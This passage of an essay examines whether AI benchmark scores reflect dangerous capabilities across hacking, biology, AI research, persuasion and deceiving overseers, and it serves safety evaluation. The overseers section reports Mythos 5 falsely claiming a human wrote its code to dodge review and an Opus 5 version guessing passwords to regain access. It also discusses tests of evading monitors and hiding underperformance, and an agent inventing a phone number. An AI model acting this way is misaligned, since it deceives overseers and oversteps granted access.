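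Developers probably did not train separately for Earthborne Rangers, which has no commercial value and was almost unknown. A more general improvement in planning, note-taking and inferring rules would explain all three results. That improvement could come from training on many other games and long tasks. Ning and colleagues showed a similar effect on a small scale, when practice on their Witness puzzles helped a model with unpublished ones. The results are therefore evidence against a strictly contingent world, but all three tests are turn-based games with definite rules and goals, so they are weaker evidence about skills that do not resemble a game.

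Epoch AI also plots each model's Earthborne Rangers score against the score that Epoch AI's general index would predict. This comes closer to Burnham's test than the raw scores do. But Epoch AI fits such prediction curves to the models' own scores, so the curves cannot reveal a weakness or score inflation that all models share.

### Training one skill and testing others

Researchers can avoid the problem that everything improves at once by training a model on only one skill and seeing what changes.

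*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* does this for programming. It tests seven public models that other groups had trained to score higher on SWE-bench, using records of agents resolving software issues. The models do three new kinds of task from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing function from its description, finishing a half-written function, and using an error report to find and repair the one damaged function in a file. The paper also tests them on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The table compares each model with the model it was trained from.

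| Test | Models that improved | Median change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (trained) | 7 of 7 | +27.4 | +13.4 to +33.2 |
| Writing a function | 6 of 7 | +2.5 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Finishing a function | 1 of 7 | −5.0 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
| Repairing a function | 1 of 7 | −6.7 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −0.9 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

The training raised SWE-bench scores a great deal but did almost nothing for scores on other tests. Of the 28 results on those tests, 10 improved and 18 got worse. Most of the changes are small, and the researchers warn against reading much into any single one because each test was run only once. The slight gain in writing functions appeared in six of the seven models, so it may be real. More surprisingly, models trained to fix bugs became worse at repairing functions in a codebase, a task their training was meant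 to help with.

Part of the explanation may be that the test did not bring out the models' full abilities. The models had learned to work as agents, searching through files and running code over many steps, but the researchers asked for a single answer without tools. Two of the seven models, including the one with the largest losses, sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five mostly kept to the required format and still did not improve.

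The researchers also trained two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each of the three Django tasks in turn. Scores on the trained task rose by 5 to 23 points every time. On the tasks that a model had not trained for, 5 results improved and 13 got worse. These are small, fairly old models, and the training was much narrower than anything a leading developer would use. Leading models usually improve on a broad range of tests from one generation to the next, which the researchers regard as better evidence of general progress.

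#### From mathematics and puzzles to other subjects

Results for reasoning are more mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) took more than 20 open-weight models that do well at mathematics and tested them on science questions, code, planning, logic, conversation and following instructions. Some models' gains in mathematics carried over to these tasks, and others' did not. Because the models came from different developers, this comparison alone cannot show why.

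*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared training on six domains. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the training examples came from a different domain, most clearly on the easier mathematics and code tests. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables gained little unless the model trained on them directly. The researchers attribute this to pre-training, where models absorb a lot of mathematics, code and science that reinforcement learning on almost any domain then helps to bring out. If so, much of what looks like transfer is ability the model already had. Training on all six domains together improved reasoning with little sign that one domain interfered with another, so a developer with enough data can avoid the losses that narrow training causes.

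The most striking positive result is in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), where a 7-billion-parameter model got better at difficult olympiad mathematics after further training on logic puzzles alone. A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, so the scores are higher than most users would see. Learning from worked puzzle solutions added 7 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles added 6 more. The full training method raised the score from 16% to 36%. The model had learned basic reasoning steps from the puzzles and combined them into longer chains of calculating and checking. However, it had almost certainly seen plenty of mathematics earlier in its training.

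The same training can also improve an untrained skill in one model and weaken it in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Adding programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming but produced no general gain. When the researchers trained the models on worked examples instead, Gemma-3 got worse on all the untrained tasks, while Qwen3 improved in knowledge and planning but got worse on most others. These results do not contradict earlier studies, which suggested that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks better than gains from worked examples, but they show that reinforcement learning can also make a model lose skills it already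 had.

### Close and distant abilities

Neither of Burnham's worlds fits all this evidence. Training on puzzles helped with olympiad mathematics, which would not happen in a strictly contingent world. But the same training pushed two models in opposite directions, and learning to fix software faults left a model worse at a simpler version of the job. Neither result would occur in a strictly deep world.

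A skill's resemblance to the trained one is a poor guide to whether it will improve. Olympiad mathematics improved and repairs to Django functions got worse, even though repairing a Django function looks much closer to SWE-bench than olympiad mathematics looks to logic puzzles. Two other conditions seem to matter more. The model needs relevant knowledge from pre-training, and the new task has to call for reasoning steps, or a way of working, that the training rewarded.

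An untrained ability that meets both conditions will probably improve as models get better at coding, mathematics and science, though no one can say by how much. Answering written questions about a well-documented laboratory method is probably one such ability. If a leading model does badly on a test of such an ability, testers should check whether the test set-up is at fault before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

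A low score is more likely to be accurate for abilities further from the trained ones, such as judging from a blurred photograph why a cell culture is dying. Little text describes such judgements in detail, and training on code gives no practice in them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the controlled experiments used small models and narrow training. Leading developers train on a vast range of tasks and may get more transfer. A low score can also go out of date quickly, as one did in less than three months on Earthborne Rangers, so testers need to repeat such tests with each major new model.

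## Are dangerous capabilities really untargeted?

Some dangerous capabilities are much closer to being untargeted than others. Developers openly try to build models that can do AI research. They rarely try to build models that can attack computers or design pathogens, but they train hard for programming and test their models on biology, which require many of the same skills. Mass persuasion and secretly working against a model's supervisors come closest to being untargeted, and developers train their models to do neither. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, and other developers may train differently.

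### Cyberattack

An attacker first needs a vulnerability, a flaw that weakens a program's security, and then an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

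Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The attack used a number so far out of range that a comparison overflowed, and the system treated it as both too low and too high.

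The researchers put each program in an isolated environment and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially just asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. This kind of test avoids contamination because the flaws were previously unknown, so the model could not have memorised them.

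The largest improvement was in writing exploits. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more cases. AISI tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access.

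A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which was probably true. Anthropic seems to have used much the same set-up for both models, so most of the rise from 2 to 181 came from the new model rather than better elicitation. The low score was fairly accurate for Opus 4.6 but a poor guide to what the next model could do.

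#### Did Anthropic train for it?

Anthropic had already trained at least one model directly on security work. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the hacking skills of the company's earlier models as by-products of making them generally useful. For Sonnet 4.5, however, a small research team worked on improving the model's ability to find and repair vulnerabilities and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as skill at writing malware.

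This is compatible with what Carlini and colleagues write about Mythos Preview, especially if they mainly mean its skill at writing exploits. But they add that the same improvements make a model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, the Sonnet 4.5 team was training a skill close to attack, even though it meant to help defenders. Any of the team's methods or data that Anthropic reused for Mythos Preview would have helped with attack too.

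Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a cleaner test. Willison quotes the company's statement that it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives both models' results on ExploitBench, where a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, produced 132.

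Hacking ability can therefore improve a lot from one model to the next even when the developer avoids training for it. It meets both conditions for an untrained ability to improve, because pre-training data includes a lot about security and training on coding rewards the same kind of reasoning. Models probably also get some direct practice, because some of the bugs they learn to fix in ordinary software are security flaws. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same score on Anthropic's index of general capability (162.1 and 161.3), so general capability does not explain why Mythos 5 is better at writing exploits. One possible reason is that Mythos 5 had more security training.

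While training Opus 4.7 in early 2026, Anthropic also experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's hacking ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* counts the hacking benchmark Cybench as "optimized-for" because developers report scores on it. The label fits Sonnet 4.5, since Anthropic used Cybench to show what its security team had achieved. It reported that the model solved 76.5% of the tasks within ten attempts, up from 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7 about six months earlier. The same rule would give the wrong answer for Opus 5, because Anthropic publishes that model's hacking scores but says it did not train for them.

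#### How hard do testers try?

Anthropic made a reasonable effort to get a high score from Opus 5 on ExploitBench. It switched off the safeguards, raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12, and ran a second version of the test in which software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. That prompt raised the average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps toward a full exploit. Anthropic did not build a special agent to raise the score, though a determined attacker might.

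Others do build such agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Once models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, it cannot show how much more they can do.

People who test only the public version of a model may be measuring a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but only selected partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to the public and has classifiers, programs that detect requests about high-risk subjects such as hacking. When they detect one, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Opus 4.8 wrote few exploits on ExploitBench, so an outsider testing Fable 5 could miss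 almost all of the underlying model's hacking skill, however good the prompts.

### Biology

Developers treat biology as both a product and a danger. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 covers coding and office work, but it also includes six tests in the life sciences, among them protein design and laboratory protocols. This suggests that Anthropic wants customers to know about the model's skill in biology.

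OpenAI promotes its models' biology skills too. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that these general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. Specialised biology models usually do this work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the laboratory results:

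| Task | Designs that bound | Designs tested | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New small proteins for five targets | 35 | 322 | 10.9% |
| Redesigned binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 128 | 182 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 179 | 272 | 66% |

For the new proteins, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9% therefore measures a combination of systems. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, but the two figures come from separate experiments. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of protein design, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

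OpenAI's word "intrinsic" suggests that the skill belongs to the general model, but it leaves open how much biology the company put into training. OpenAI now measures and advertises protein design, so it is becoming a targeted ability even if it began as a by-product. Protein design has obvious medical uses, but Anthropic warns that better design of biological sequences would also help people create many kinds of threat, including new toxins.

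#### Training and safeguards against misuse

Developers also try to keep users from getting dangerous biological knowledge, and their methods affect test scores differently. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss. Such filtering can make a model less capable, and a low score is then accurate. Refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place, as OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss showed. Classifiers like those on Fable 5 do not change the model.

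To avoid refusals, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. For Opus 5, it also tested versions from several points in training and reported the best score on each biology test. Reporting the best score makes sense when the aim is to find the most a model can do, but that score partly reflects luck.

Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of practical virology with images, while the experts who took it averaged 0.221. But Anthropic judged Mythos 5 more capable in this field, so it ran only automated tests on Opus 5. It did not have experts try to draw out dangerous help or run trials with human participants. Anthropic also concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers".

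One small experiment suggests that these automated tests overstated Opus 5's ability. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of them. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to its near-identical relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to establish much, but they show that a test of a dangerous ability can also overstate a model's ability.

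### AI research

AI research counts as a dangerous capability because a model that could do the work of a leading laboratory's staff might speed up AI development so much that people could not manage the risks. It is also the clearest case of a dangerous capability that developers train for, because the work is largely programming and running experiments, and AI companies want models that can do both for their own research and for their customers.

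Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were not close to this point, because it could be confident that a model that failed them lacked the necessary skills. Opus 5 now beats the highest human threshold on all but two of the tasks. In one task, it made a piece of code run 449 times as fast. Anthropic equates a 300-fold improvement with 40 hours of human work.

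Anthropic nevertheless concluded in July 2026 that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. It based this mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. It also cited internal measures, only partly published for competitive reasons, showing that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Opus 5 had excellent scores but was still a limited substitute for researchers, just as high-scoring models often disappoint in other jobs. Developers do train for this dangerous capability, so benchmark scores may well overstate it.

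Fable 5 also has a classifier for this field, which blocks requests for help building frontier language models. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may have weaker safeguards. The restriction applies to outside users and does not limit the company's own research.

### Persuasion

No major developer advertises a model's ability to manipulate voters, but ordinary training may contribute to it. Anthropic pays people to choose the answers they prefer and trains its models on those choices. Chatbot Arena likewise rewards models whose answers its visitors prefer. Writing what people like to read differs from changing their minds, but the skills overlap.

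Anthropic tests whether a model can run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 was "well below" the level needed, and the finished model refused. The test measures how well a model plans and manages a campaign, so the result is weak evidence about persuasion. A model could fail the test and still write very persuasive messages for a person who runs the campaign. Without a comparison of ordinary and intensive elicitation, nobody can tell whether the result understates the model's ability.

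### Deceiving or acting against overseers

Developers train their models to be honest and to accept supervision. This changes what a model tends to do but may leave it able to deceive. To measure that ability, testers have to ask for it, for example by telling a model to carry out a hidden task during an ordinary job without alerting a monitor. On two such tests, SHADE-Arena and LinuxArena, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent Claude models but less often than Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also ran experiments designed to bring out stealth, and tested whether the model could hide a secret password.

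Reinforcement learning can accidentally give a model some practice at this. Training that rewards whatever passes a check encourages a model to consider how the grader works, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became more aware of the grader as training went on. During internal use, Mythos 5 once tried to claim that a human had written its code, in order to avoid a second review. An intermediate version of Opus 5 lost access to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic considers such behaviour an attempt to finish the user's task rather than a plan against the model's overseers. Even so, long tasks with obstacles may teach some of the skills such a plan would need.

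These tests are also unusually easy for the model to distort. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Opus 5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Opus 5, but it may have missed some.

| Domain | Training that may build the ability | Training or safeguards against it | Testing effort | Is it targeted? |
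|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Coding; security work on Sonnet 4.5 | No cyber training for Opus 4.8 or 5; classifiers | Substantial, but many tests are too easy | Partly, and very close to coding |
| Biology | General science; possibly protein design | Data filtering, refusals, classifiers | Uneven; automated only for Opus 5 | Partly |
| AI research | Coding and experiments | Classifier for outside users | Substantial; staff also use the model daily | Yes |
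| Persuasion | Learning from people's preferences | Refusals | Narrow | Mostly not |
| Acting against overseers | Long tasks and automatic graders, by accident | Training for honesty and oversight | Several specialised tests | No |

### What developers gain and lose from a high score

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can keep a model off the market. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model's skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons for withholding it. Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate customers. A company that wants to use Opus 5 to test its own network for weaknesses has to apply for an exemption.

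Even an honest developer therefore has a reason to stop testing once a model has scored below the level that would trigger restrictions.

Developers have less reason to want a low score once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's safety policy defines a level called CB-1, at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company treats Opus 5 as having reached that level, without claiming to have proved it, and applies the matching safeguards. A low score would therefore gain the company little, but it also has less reason to measure the capability precisely. Its system card says the company may discuss such cases in less detail.

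More is at stake at CB-2, which covers new weapons that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached this level, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. When Opus 5 then matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was the weaker model, partly on the basis of the small protein-design experiment. Anthropic may well be right, but it ran no new human trials that could have shown the opposite. A developer should want at least as much evidence before lowering an estimate of danger as before raising one.

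In cybersecurity, developers can sell a dangerous ability as a product. Anthropic charges the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million that it writes. Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for its own group of approved companies. Security firms want the model that finds the most flaws, so developers have a commercial reason to bring out this skill fully. No company sells a model's ability to hide its actions from overseers, so the effort put into bringing out that ability depends on the company's concern for safety and on outside pressure.

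Developers can also have a commercial reason not to train for a skill. Willison noted that Anthropic had avoided teaching Opus 5 how to exploit vulnerabilities, and said he hoped this would keep the US government from shutting it down.

### Have outside reviewers found the tests adequate?

Reviewers have often accepted a developer's conclusion but found its evidence too weak. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises Anthropic for saying only that its RE-Bench scores and METR's, which differed greatly, were "not directly comparable". The post suggests that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. It accepts that there may have been a good reason, but argues that the company should have explained it.

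In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR agreed with the revised report that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

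METR reached a similar conclusion in May on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agrees that the risk of a resulting catastrophe is very low, but calls Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR agrees partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. Anthropic again planned changes, which METR expected the public report to reflect.

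Anthropic's report on automated research concentrates on AI because the company understands that field best, and treats it as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. This is reasonable if developers train hardest for AI research, since models should then become dangerous there first. But AI could fail to give early warning about another science if a developer trains models for that science directly, as may be happening with protein design.

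For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their control. Reviews of this kind can expose gaps in a developer's reasoning, but they do not measure how far better elicitation would raise a score. To measure that, the reviewers would need the time, computing power and access to rerun the tests themselves.

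## Does the gap between benchmarks and practice tell us anything about dangerous capabilities?

High-scoring models have disappointed in practice, but whether this is reassuring about hacking or biological weapons depends on the cause. If developers inflated the scores by training for the tests, the gap between scores and practice is limited to the tests they train for. If real work is harder than tests in ways that apply everywhere, attackers would face the same difficulties as office workers.

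### Dividing up the gap

The benchmark-to-practice gap is a model's score minus its success rate in real work. Real work often makes demands that a test leaves out, such as coping with vague instructions or with equipment that breaks. The points that a model loses to them are called "missing demands" here. If the user elicits the model well, its success in practice equals its ability minus the missing demands. Since a score is ability plus inflation minus the elicitation shortfall, it follows that

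**gap = inflation − elicitation shortfall + missing demands**

The table uses invented numbers for a coding test and a test of a dangerous capability. For the second test, it shows two possible sizes of the missing demands.

| | Coding | Danger, heavy missing demands | Danger, light missing demands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Inflation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Elicitation shortfall | 2 | 20 | 20 |
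| Ability | 82 | 60 | 60 |
| Missing demands | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Success in practice | 52 | 30 | 55 |
| Gap | 38 | 10 | −15 |

Subtracting the 38-point coding gap from the danger score of 40% would give an estimated success rate of 2%. The true rate is 30%, or 55% if the demands missing from the test are light. In the second case, the model does better in practice than on the test.

The 10 points of inflation came from training for that particular coding test, so they are no reason to discount the danger score. The effect of demands missing from the test may carry over to dangerous tasks, because vague instructions could cause a model to fail in a criminal gang as easily as in an office. How many of the 30 points carry over depends on how similar the demands of the two jobs are.

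We can't tell what makes up a gap from its size. The same 38 points could be all inflation, with no missing demands and no shortfall. Observed gaps also include users' failures to get the most out of the model, which the equation leaves out. If an attacker got 10 points less out of the model than a skilled user, the attacker would succeed 20% or 45% of the time.

Subtraction is also a simplification. Suppose a real job adds three stages that the test omits, and the model gets through each 80% of the time. An ability of 82 then yields 82 × 0.8³, or 42, and an ability of 60 yields 31. Subtracting the 40 points lost in the first case from 60 would give 20 instead of 31.

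### Targeting or difficulty?

People who think the gap is mostly an effect of targeting can point out that developers train models on tasks that can be specified exactly and checked automatically. Models become very good at those tasks and stay weaker at the vague parts of the same job. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, gives an example on an Epoch AI podcast. In his benchmark MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and must reimplement the program exactly. Models rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code in the original, a job he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They could do something that large because they could always check their progress.

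On this view, the developer's choices produce the gap, because training raises the model's score on the exact parts of the work and a lack of training leaves it weak at the rest. Nobody has trained a model for a test of virus troubleshooting in this way, so there is no reason to expect a gap of the same size, or even in the same direction, on that test.

The opposing view is that real work is harder than anything that fits in a test. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected a score of 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to come with much larger economic effects than it did. He suspects that long, complex real-world tasks are inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark, and that better designs will keep running into this problem. His colleague Greg Burnham puts more of the blame on how people interpret the scores. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks,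 the model is given the documents it needs and has to produce one document. Burnham thinks people should conclude from a high score only that the model can do self-contained tasks like these.

Among dangerous capabilities, the difficulty argument is strongest for biology. Testers cannot ethically stage a real attack with a pathogen, so they must use written questions and harmless substitutes, which may leave out more of the real task than coding tests do. If so, a model that outscores virologists on written tests should fall at least as far short in a laboratory as a high-scoring coding model does in a company.

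These explanations lead to different predictions about tests that developers have not trained for. The gap should be small on those tests if targeting causes it, but large there too if the cause is the difficulty of real work.

### Software

#### The developer trials

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced open-source developers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the paper's abstract. The developers did 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

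Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown surprised both METR and outside experts.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers finished 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect (METR, 2026). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

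These estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR also could not reliably measure the working time of people who ran several agents at once. It believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

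Subtracting a 19% slowdown from a benchmark score would be a mistake, because the trials measured how long a person took with a model's help. An expert who knows the code well can lose time checking a model's work even when half of it is right. The results also depend on how well the developers used the tools. The first trial is good evidence that benchmark scores were a poor guide to usefulness in early 2025, but it cannot show how much of the gap came from inflated scores.

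#### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A more informative study has human experts mark solutions that an automatic grader has already marked. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted.

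The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get 50% on this scale. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their score from the automatic grader, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

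The same code was both tested and reviewed, so a model that had memorised a good fix would pass both. Contamination may have raised both scores, but it cannot explain the 24-point gap between them. Most of the gap comes from things that maintainers care about and the tests do not check. Some solutions broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, while others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's standards. A small part of the gap may be another kind of inflation, if training taught the models to pass tests without solving the problem.

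The 24-point gap probably overstates how much the demands missing from the benchmark would hold back a skilled user. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and does not claim that the models lack the ability. But it also asked the maintainers not to reject code for lacking its own tests, which removed an ordinary requirement.

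The audited models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and the newer ones had begun to meet these demands. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced more solutions whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in quality. METR also found that the rate at which maintainers accepted solutions was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

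#### FrontierCode

Other researchers have tried to put the missing demands into a benchmark. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, describes one in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, taking into account its style, its tests and whether it changes more than it should. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

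Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) gives models less complete instructions than most coding tests. Cognition contrasts it with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of part of a software library. In that task, the instructions list the features to leave out and specify the 5,000-fold speed-up that a hidden check will require. A FrontierCode request may describe a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug, which a thorough programmer would also fix. Reviewers also expect a model to reuse existing code and write tests that would catch real mistakes.

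| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |

A solution gets zero if it breaks an essential requirement and otherwise gets partial credit for the criteria it meets, so Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is not the share of its solutions that maintainers would accept. The tasks also became harder in version 2.0, so the drops do not measure how inflated the version 1.1 scores were. The model solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and the tasks have 43% more essential requirements.

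The drops vary widely, however. Opus 5.5 kept five-sixths of its earlier score and Kimi K3 kept two-fifths, though their earlier scores were only ten points apart. This could be because some developers tuned their models for the earlier version, or because the newer version demands a thoroughness that weaker models find especially hard. Either way, models with fairly similar scores on one coding test can differ a great deal once a test includes more of the job, so a single allowance for the gap would not suit all of them.

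#### What the software evidence favours

In software, most of the gap between benchmarks and practice seems to come from demands of real work that benchmarks leave out, rather than from inflated scores. The 24 points in METR's audit are well above 0 to 5 points, a reasonable estimate of inflation for most established benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified may have had more inflation because of its contamination and faulty tests, but that would be in addition to the 24 points.

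But the difficulty is less permanent than Adamczewski's argument suggests. Models produced better code with each generation, and benchmarks like FrontierCode give developers a way to train for the qualities that are still missing. Some real-world demands have also turned out to be easy. In the app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through Apple's review. It succeeded, although a person had to intervene once, avoidably, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Development used only $25 worth of tokens, and nearly all the remaining cost came from repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished the review. The agent also invented a phone number for one of the forms. An honest company would consider that a failure but a spammer would not, so the gap between benchmarks and practice can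 be smaller for someone who ignores the rules.

### Biology

#### From written questions to the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can help with difficult practical problems in virus experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even in the experts' own specialities. Safety researchers use the test to look for dangerous capabilities, and it isn't widely used to advertise models, so its scores should be less inflated than those of a famous coding benchmark.

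*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether such scores translate into practical help. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The tasks modelled the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

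The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

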